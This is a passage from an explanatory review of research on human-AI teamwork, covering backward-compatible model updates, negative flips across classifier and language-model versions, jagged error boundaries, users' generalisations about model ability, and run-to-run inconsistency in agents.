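Teaching can make up for irregular errors more easily than for a long rule. Exceptions make a rule harder to discover, but a user who hears the rule from the developer doesn't have to discover it. As the clinic example showed, knowing the rule can still help when errors are two-sided.

A user who has been told a rule for where a system fails still has to remember it and recognise the cases it covers. Stringham and colleagues' participants misapplied one-sentence descriptions minutes after learning them, and a longer rule would give them more to misapply. Software can take over both tasks by displaying the description alongside each case it covers, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. They still recommend short, memorable descriptions, citing the 2019 findings on parsimony as a reason. If the software can recognise the cases, the developer could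 also have the system abstain on them.

Teaching therefore depends on a simple error boundary, or at least on a few short rules that cover most of the errors. Developers can sometimes use fewer rules if they word them better. One participant in the bird task, who had seen no descriptions, noticed that the AI usually recognised the main type of bird but could get the subtype wrong. That rule covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

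When no short list of rules covers most of the errors, confidence scores are the better option, provided they have high sensitivity. In effect, they give the user a short rule, such as "override the system when its confidence is below 80%". This rule has one condition and uses a number that is always on the screen, even when the error boundary is complicated in terms of the patients' features. The user still needs to know whether she can do better than the system on the cases she takes over.

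## What happens to users' knowledge when the system is updated?

Users who learn where a system fails learn the failures of one version. Developers often replace that version with a more accurate one, which may fail on different cases. In the readmission example, the doctor's classifier is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues then suppose that an update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may keep trusting the system on these patients and make wrong decisions about them.

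Suppose 800 of her 1,000 patients are elderly. The old classifier is right about all of them and wrong about 50 of the 200 younger patients, so she follows its advice on elderly patients and decides about the younger ones herself. The new classifier is right about all the younger patients and wrong about 20 elderly ones. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, she earns $32 with the old classifier. If she doesn't change her habits, she earns $28 with the new one, although it makes fewer than half as many errors. If she accepted all its advice, she would earn $36.

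The new errors cost her $4, and she misses another $8 by overriding good advice. She should go on accepting the new classifier's advice on elderly patients, because it is still correct for 97.5% of them. She should change how she handles its advice on younger patients, but she may be slow to find this out because she has stopped paying attention to that advice.

### Compatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's mental models. Let *h*₁ be the old model and *h*₂ the new one, let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the system on case *x*, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) mean that *u* is the right action for that case. An update is locally compatible with the user's mental model if, for every *x*,

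[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

In words, wherever the user trusts the system and the old model was right, the new model is right too. An update is globally compatible if this holds for every case the old model got right, whether or not anybody trusted it there:

*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every possible mental model. This is useful to a developer with many users, because the developer can rarely track what each user believes or give each one a different update.

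Few real updates fully meet the global standard, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close they come with a compatibility score, which is the number of cases both models get right divided by the number the old model got right. In the example, the old classifier correctly classified 800 elderly and 150 younger patients, 950 in total. The new one correctly classifies 780 of those elderly patients and all 150 of the younger ones, so the score is 930/950 = 0.979.

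That is a high score for an update that costs the doctor money, and any update between two classifiers this accurate would score at least as high. The score reaches 0 only if the new model fails on every case the old one got right, not whenever all the errors are new, as Bansal and colleagues write. All 20 errors are new in this example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses a measure that shows the problem better. It divides the number of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, by the new model's total number of errors. In the example, the result is 100%.

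The compatibility score also doesn't depend on what the user believes. If the 20 new errors had involved younger patients whom the old classifier got right, the score would still be 0.979. But the update would be locally compatible with the doctor's mental model, and she would keep earning $32.

### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in their assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds with Marvin, which was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. At first its error boundary had two conditions, such as "blue and square". The update then differed between three groups:

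- **Same boundary.** The rule stayed the same, although Marvin made fewer errors.
- **Compatible boundary.** The rule gained a condition, so that Marvin might fail only on small blue squares. It made no new errors.
- **Incompatible boundary.** The new rule also had three conditions, but it covered objects on which Marvin had been right.

The compatible update improved the teams' performance. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than Bansal and colleagues projected they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. This projection extends the earlier results beyond round 75. No group played all 150 rounds without an update, so the comparison is weaker than one between two groups of workers.

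The payoffs show why an incompatible update can do so much harm. The table gives average earnings in cents per round, assuming the incompatible rule has no overlap with the old one.

| Update | Worker keeps the old rule | Worker knows the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | – |
| Same boundary | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Compatible | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Incompatible | 0.2 | 3.4 |

A worker who knows the old rule cannot lose money from the first two updates. She cannot gain from the same-boundary update either, because she should still override Marvin on all blue squares. With the incompatible update, she loses 3 cents per round until she learns the new rule and gains 0.2 cents per round after that. To come out ahead, she has to play more than 16 times as many rounds as she needs to learn the rule. If she needs five rounds, she has to play more than 80, and only 75 remained in the game. The experiment therefore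 measured the loss from the disruption but was too short to show whether the better Marvin would eventually have made up for it.

Workers in the incompatible group also had to learn a longer rule, with three conditions instead of two. Some of their loss may come from the added length rather than the change itself. A fourth group, given a new rule with two conditions, would have separated the two effects.

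### Do ordinary updates introduce new errors?

In the game, the researchers set the compatibility of each update. To find out what happens when developers simply retrain a model, they trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using real data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and small neural networks. The table shows averages over 500 runs.

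| Method | Data | AUROC, old model | AUROC, new model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

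Every new model ranked cases by risk better than the old one, but each got at least about a quarter of the old model's correct cases wrong. The score of 0.40 is surprisingly low, since it means the new model got 60% of those cases wrong. It could do that and still be at least as accurate overall only if the old model was right in no more than about 62% of cases. The table reports AUROC, not accuracy, so the new model may have ranked patients better without giving more correct answers.

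The test also overstates what users would lose in a typical update. Few developers release a model trained on 200 examples and then update it with 25 times as much data. A model that weak gets some cases right by luck, and users could hardly have learned to trust it on those.

Even similar models can fail on different cases. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were corrections and half were new errors, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy.

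### Penalising new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model, so it has no reason to prefer a compatible update. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, in the following steps:

1. Note which training cases the old model gets right.
2. For every case, calculate the ordinary loss *L*, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the new model gives to the true answer.
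3. If the old model got the case right, add the same loss again, multiplied by a weight *λ*. Otherwise, add nothing.
4. Adjust the new model to reduce the total.

The formula is *L*c = *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the new model's ordinary loss and the dissonance *D* equals *L* on cases the old model got right and 0 on all others. If the new model gives the true answer a probability of 40%, for example, *L* is 0.92. With *λ* = 2, the total loss is 2.75 if the old model got the case right and 0.92 if it did not. Training therefore gives more weight to keeping the old model's successes than to correcting its errors.

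Bansal and colleagues compared this penalty for new errors with two alternatives that reward the new model for imitating the old model's probabilities, either on all cases or only on those the old model got right. The penalty for new errors gave the best combination of accuracy and compatibility on all three datasets. Imitating the old model on all cases copies its mistakes, and imitating it only where it was right still copies its poorly calibrated confidence. If the old model gave the correct answer a probability of only 55%, imitation pulls the new model towards 55%, while the penalty for new errors pulls it towards 100%.

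A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate, as *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a follow-up on tailoring this trade-off to individual users, also notes. With logistic regression, the first half of the gain in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it by increasing amounts. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* concludes that developers can at least make the gains that sacrifice little accuracy. Where more compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, it recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

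Yan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking with image classifiers. They trained the same type of network twice on the same data and tried several ways of keeping the second close to the first. The simplest method, which gives extra weight to images the old model got right, has the same form as the 2019 penalty. Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one on every image, with six times as much weight on images the old model got right. The compatibility scores below are calculated from their figures.

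| Method | Error rate of new model | Negative flips, share of all images | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 0.91 |
| Extra weight on old successes | 29.3% | 5.7% | 0.92 |
| Imitation on old successes only | 31.5% | 5.3% | 0.92 |
| Imitation on all images | 31.1% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 0.97 |

On a second dataset, of plants and animals, extra weight on old successes even increased negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%.

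The quality of the old model probably explains much of the difference. In 2019 the old model had learned from 200 examples and was a poor one to imitate, while the two models here were equally good. When Yan and colleagues replaced the old network with a larger one, imitation lost more accuracy. Focal distillation still left fewer negative flips than extra weight did (2.9% against 3.8%), but its error rate was higher (26.5% against 24.4%). Developers therefore have more reason to penalise new errors when the new model is much better than the old one, and more reason to imitate the old model when the update is minor.

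Yan and colleagues reduced flips further, to 1.7%, by averaging 16 networks for the old model and another 16 for the new one. Averaging cancels some of the accidental differences between networks, but it multiplies the computation required. Avoiding flips doesn't preserve everything users may rely on. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also lose robustness, so an attacker may be able to change an answer they couldn't change before.

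### New versions of language models

Language models also lose correct answers when developers update them. *MUSCLE* (2024) found these losses, called negative flips, in a variety of updates and tasks, with some rates above 60%. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better. Some of the high rates come from summarization tasks, where a small drop in a continuous quality score counts as a flip. The paper also describes an adapter, a small trained addition to the new model, that reduced the flips and mostly kept the performance gains.

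In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The table gives the range across these updates, with flip rates converted into compatibility scores.

| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
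| GPQA (hard science questions) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

In one case, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. An update of Mistral had the lowest score in the table. It was 1.8 points more accurate on MATH than the old version but failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved.

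Many of the correct answers lost on GPQA were probably lucky guesses, since the models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Chance affects the other tests too, because Sheng and Lu recorded only one answer per question from each model. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted only changes larger than the random variation between answers. From Llama 3 to 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but it improved on 11.0% of questions and fell on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with improvement on 15.3% of questions and decline on 12.7%.

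For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared these results with single answers at temperature 0. Based on the single answers, 329 questions seemed to have changed, but 83 of them had not changed reliably. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. The flips seen in one run are therefore a rough guide to which questions users can still rely on the system to answer.

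Some of the changes depended on the subject of the question. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. A lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score would have ended up with a model that was worse at law.

These experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sheng and Lu chose open models because their methods need internal data that commercial services do not provide. Hosted services can change too. Cacioli cites Chen and others (2024), who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

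A developer could keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, choosing the requests with measures of how much the update had changed the model's behaviour. This caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips, but overall accuracy changed by only −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also got wrong some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the measures after seeing the results, so a developer should expect smaller benefits. Users would find such a system harder to learn, since its errors would depend on which model had answered.

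### Do users notice?

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied what users make of a change of model in face recognition software that helps people identify subjects of historical photographs. In an online experiment, each participant searched for matches to eight photographs. For each photograph, the software used a model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random, without telling the participant which. The researchers expected participants to recognise a change of model, but report that participants had difficulty doing so. In a separate two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for Civil War photographs could switch between the two models themselves, and they developed differing theories of how the models worked.

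No one can learn an error boundary from eight photographs, so the experiment is more about first impressions than lost knowledge. People do sometimes notice changes in products they use regularly. Mohanty and colleagues mention online discussions of apparent changes in GitHub Copilot's programming suggestions, and a backlash when updates changed how the companion chatbot Replika talked. But users can notice a change in manner more easily than a change in which answers are wrong.

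Users may also keep their old beliefs about a system after it improves. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people who had worked with an overconfident system continued to rely on it wrongly even after its confidence became well calibrated. This suggests that an unannounced improvement may not help users for some time, even if it introduces no new errors.

### When a system improves fast

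Under this definition, a compatible new model must stay correct wherever the old model was correct, but it can fix any number of the old model's errors. Compatibility therefore does not hold a fast-improving system to the limits of its predecessor, and a perfect model would be compatible with all earlier versions. Compatibility conflicts with accuracy when a new model cannot be right everywhere and training it to keep an old success means losing several new ones.

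Incompatibility matters less when an update brings a larger improvement. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 98%, and all the remaining errors fall on objects the worker trusts. Her earnings drop from 3.2 to 2.8 cents per round if she keeps her old rule, but rise to 3.6 if she accepts every recommendation. If she takes *n* rounds to change her habits, she recovers her losses 2*n* rounds after the update, compared with 16*n* for the update from 80% to 85%. The case for compatibility is therefore strongest for small updates, where *MUSCLE* also found the most negative flips.

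In a staged release, the developer first gives the update to a small share of users and compares their decisions with everyone else's. In the readmission example, this would reveal that doctors who used the more accurate classifier earned less. The trial has to last long enough for users to adjust, or the developer will reject updates that would have helped later.

Developers can also keep old versions available, as the Civil War website did when it added the newer model alongside the old one. A hospital could then stay with one version until it has time to retrain its doctors, and skip some updates so that they relearn less often. In the meantime, it would miss the corrections in the newer versions, and the developer would have to maintain several versions.

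A change note can help users benefit from an update immediately. The doctor needs only one sentence telling her that the new classifier is reliable for younger patients too. If she acted on it, she would earn $36 instead of $28. Bansal and colleagues doubt that such notes are always possible, because updates may be frequent, may change too much for people to relearn, and often can't be summarized in a way people understand. A developer could look for a summary by fitting one error tree to the negative flips and another to the errors the update corrected.

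Developers of language models may only be able to note how performance changed in whole subjects. But even in law, where Qwen 3 got worse overall, its answers improved on about four questions for every five on which they deteriorated. A lawyer who read a note that the model was "worse at law" would know to be more careful, but not which answers to check.

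## Do language models have error boundaries that people can learn?

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues defined the error boundary for classifiers, which receive the same set of features for every case and return one of a few labels. Language models also get some cases right and others wrong, but parts of that definition fit poorly with tasks like drafting contracts, planning holidays and finding bugs.

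Under the definition, each output is either right or wrong, but a language model's output can be partly right. Suppose a model writes reports that contain ten facts each, and gets each fact right 98% of the time, independently of the others. About 82% of its reports will be free of errors, so a reader who needs all ten facts will find the model less reliable than a reader who needs only one.

Requests to a language model also have no common list of features. A hospital can describe its classifier's failures as "over 75 with kidney disease" because every patient record contains an age and a diagnosis, but a request for a poem and a request for a tax calculation share no such fields. Even the wording of a request can affect whether the model answers correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes a user whose chatbot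 fails when she writes "Add 3913 and 92" but gives the right answer to "3913 + 92 =".

Users also choose the cases. Patients arrive at a hospital whether or not its classifier suits them, but people decide what to ask a chatbot, partly by guessing what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore measure a model's performance on the questions people bring to it. In simplified notation, this is

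Σ *s*(*x*) × *t*(*x*),

where *s*(*x*) is the share of the user's questions that are *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. In an ordinary test the shares are fixed. Here they depend on the user's beliefs about the model, so a model can answer every question that another model answers, and more besides, but still do worse in use.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second is good at all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common and the payoffs are those of the assembly-line game, she earns an average of 1.3 cents per question with the first model and loses 2.7 cents with the second. She would earn 2.7 cents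 per question with the second model if she knew its error boundary.

### Jaggedness

The second model in this example is jagged, meaning it fails on tasks people find easy and succeeds on tasks people find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) mentions a well-known real case, in which ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

A jagged system can still have a simple error boundary, as the calculator does in the comparison by Anthis and colleagues. But people see only a small sample of what a language model can do and have to guess the rest. If they guess by analogy with human abilities, jaggedness will mislead them.

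Zhou and colleagues tested how well a question's difficulty for people predicts the errors of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and transforming information, for example by rearranging a timetable. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people would expect an average person to get it wrong, and asked the models each question in 15 wordings.

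The models did worse on harder items in nearly every comparison, so difficulty was a reasonable first guess at where they would fail. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking the answers. The one exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, where its record was nearly perfect. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

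These errors are two-sided, in the terms of the 2019 paper. A user who distrusts the model on difficult items will avoid many of them, but others occur on easy items, where that user trusts the model.

All these models are now old, so their error rates are out of date. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and the list cannot show how often such failures occurred.

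Dreyfuss and Raux found an even weaker connection between human difficulty and model errors. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success did not correlate with how many people got a problem wrong. The narrower range of tasks may explain the difference between the studies. Difficulty is bound to matter when problems range from short sums to 100-digit ones, but it may be little help in predicting which of two school problems a model will fail.

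### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa and colleagues studied how people form expectations about a language model from its answers. In an online survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

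For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to affect what they expected of the model in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues had to train a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. On new pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed beliefs from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow regular patterns, which a developer could study before releasing a model.

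Some of these generalisations were wrong. After people saw Llama 2 work out where the players in a football puzzle ended up, they became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded puzzle, but it failed. Seeing it solve an economics problem also made them more confident in its arithmetic, but it got a simple sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter more. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers, and varied the weight given to wrong answers. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally (0.569), but lowest when a user would rely on the model only if she was at least 99% sure of it (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca).

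This reversal is weak evidence. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. The two figures imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. These two estimates differ by about one percentage point, based on 500 sampled pairs, and BERT supplied the "human" expectations. The result does show that people expected too much of every model, including the most capable one, on the questions it failed.

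### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that such mistakes come from what they call human projection, in which people assume that an AI system has one general level of ability and finds the same tasks difficult as people do. They therefore conclude that a system that fails on an easy task must have low ability, and that one that succeeds on a hard task must have high ability and can surely do the easy ones. These conclusions are sensible for a human test-taker.

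To test this, they paid participants to predict whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve school mathematics problems. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse as the problems became harder for people, but its actual success rate did not fall. The predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as those for a person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

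Other research supports parts of this account. Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia experiment that people expect an AI system's abilities in different subjects to be highly correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar habit when people predicted GPT-4o's average choices in decision problems. Their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

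A user who assumes that an AI system has a single level of ability will find it hard to divide work between herself and the system. If it beats her on hard tasks, she concludes that it must also beat her on easy ones and gives it everything. If she thinks it is worse than she is on easy tasks, she gives it nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems, marked blue and green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to ChatGPT, which gave an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for giving everything to ChatGPT.

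The rule had one condition, which was always on the screen. Participants made 60 decisions about whom to give a problem to, learned each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then chose a policy for 20 more problems. Among the 59 people who worked with ChatGPT shown with a name and a typing effect, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave it every problem. Among the 58 who worked with the same system presented as a nameless "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. The groups were small, but the experiment suggests that developers can make a boundary easier to learn by changing how they present the system, without changing its errors.

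Chatbots can also lose users when their errors seem strange. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about baby food are equally useless, but a person who misunderstood the question might give the first. Parents who saw stranger mistakes, like the second, were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot (39% against 49%). Afterwards, 1.3% of them used it (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15 people).

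These parents reacted to the kind of error, unlike the people who bid for the diagram-drawing tool in Anthis and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the bidders saw a record of ten attempts and could count the failures, while the parents saw only mistakes and had to guess how common they were.

The experiments' findings about people will probably stay relevant longer than their findings about ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2. But Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they become more familiar with language models.

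### An economic model of jaggedness

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks how much jaggedness harms users who cannot see where a model is reliable, and whether better models will remove the problem. He uses the analogy of a bridge. The tasks lie along a river, the model's knowledge is the pylons, and the planks between pylons sag more when the span is longer. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

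In the full model, the tasks are points on a line and the correct answers vary along it like a random walk. The AI system knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length, and estimates the answers between them. For a task at *x* between known points *u* and *v*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *u*)(*v* − *x*) / (*v* − *u*).

The error is zero at each known point and greatest halfway between two neighboring ones. Its average over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6. The average gap is 1/*λ*, but a randomly chosen task lies in a gap that averages 2/*λ*, because long gaps contain more tasks. The average error that users experience is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the average error over a gap of length 1/*λ*.

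A benchmark whose questions were a random sample of users' tasks would show the error that users experience, so this doubling does not mean that every benchmark understates errors by half. The paradox becomes a problem if test questions come mostly from areas that the model knows well.

Gans gives each task a value of 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which using the system is still worthwhile, so a flawless system would be worth 1. A user who cannot tell good tasks from bad ones should adopt the system only if *q* is at least the average error, 1/(3*λ*). A user who knows what error to expect on each task uses the system only where it helps. The table applies Gans's formulas to different values of *R* = 3*λq*, the ratio of tolerable to average error.

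| *R* | Value to a user who cannot see the gaps | Value to a user who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Knowing where the system is reliable is most useful when the system is barely good enough, or not quite good enough, to use everywhere. Once its average error is half of what the user can tolerate, this knowledge adds only 0.05.

In this model, a larger AI system has more pylons. If their number doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of their time on the long ones. Gans concludes that scaling improves reliability without removing jaggedness. But a user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would now be safe everywhere, so jaggedness can persist yet stop mattering for some tasks, while still mattering for those with higher stakes. Gans also assumes that new knowledge is added at random, whereas a developer can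 aim training at known weaknesses.

Gans lists regularity, meaning more evenly spaced pylons, as another way to help users. With equal spans of 5 metres, the average span under the user's feet would fall from 6.8 to 5 metres without any new pylons. Equal spans spread the errors evenly, which helps people who cannot see where the weak points are. The 2019 proposal by Bansal and colleagues would instead gather the errors in one place that people can recognise and avoid. A developer should therefore want equal spans unless they expect users to learn the boundary, in which case a few long spans with clear signs would be better.

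Learning the boundary from experience takes longest when tasks differ in many ways and reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next. Gans derives a limit on how fast even a very sophisticated learner could learn it. Language models probably come close to this worst case. The errors of stronger models may also have fewer patterns for people to learn. Stringham and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

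### Randomness between runs

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a single answer to each question. This inconsistency is a separate problem from irregularity across cases.

Most of the randomness is deliberate. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score *z*, and the program chooses a piece with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If only two pieces are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%. Small chances of a different choice add up over a long answer. If the program has a 99% chance of picking the most likely piece at each step, it has only a 37% chance of doing so at all 100 steps of a 100-step answer.

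Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of randomness, but not the rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together. Rabanser and colleagues also mention changes in the order in which the hardware schedules calculations. They note that users cannot set the temperature for the reasoning models in the study, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

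Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such variation. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the spread of individual runs around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option every time has mostly variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean variance divided by total error.

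The measure is easiest to understand for a task that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes in a share *p* of runs, bias² is (1 − *p*)², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and their sum is 1 − *p*. The table compares error-incoherence with Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)², for four hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
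|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of the tasks, never the others | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Solves every task in half of its runs | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always solves 90% of the tasks, never the others | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Solves every task in 90% of its runs | 90% | 0.64 | 0.9 |

A good agent can therefore have high incoherence. The last agent is right far more often than the first, but its few errors are all random. They aren't tied to any kind of task, so a user can't learn a rule for predicting them.

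Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models a set of tasks, mostly science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and repeated each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task, even though both had about the same average success.

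In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less random errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were equally or more random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this might not hold if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal, because systematic errors could then outweigh random ones.

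Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers combined, while bias stayed the same. If a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of runs and another in 40%, taking the majority of 25 answers changes the chances of a correct result to 85% and 15%. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the boundary between the two questions is much sharper, which helps a user only if she can tell which question the model usually gets right.

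Users can also detect some errors by asking the model the same question twice. If the model is right in 60% of runs on a yes-or-no question, two answers will disagree 48% of the time, which shows the user that one of them is wrong. If the model is always wrong, the answers never disagree. Repetition therefore helps users catch errors that vary between runs, which no rule could describe, but they still need a rule to predict the consistent ones. Repetition is less useful for agents that act in the world, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot simply try again.

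### Measuring reliability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more consistent and predictable as they have become more accurate. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible.

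The researchers also gave the agents reworded instructions, made some of their tools fail, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The overall score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and predictability, which here means how well the agent's confidence matched its results.

Over this period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely in the research tasks. All the models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Most of the agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the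 instructions, the kind of change a user would least expect to matter.

The results for predictability were mixed. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their real success rate, but their confidence distinguished successes from failures better only in the customer service tasks. In the research tasks, this ability to distinguish them did not improve noticeably, and for some of the latest models it got worse.

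With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded half of the time on every task would score about 0.2 for outcome consistency, not 0, because chance often makes the results of five runs lopsided. The published scores therefore overstate how consistent such agents are. Errors in a test can also make an agent look unpredictable. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 of them contained mistakes, such as wrong answer keys. When the researchers left these out, predictability improved for almost all the agents, because wrong keys no longer made agents look overconfident about tasks they had solved.

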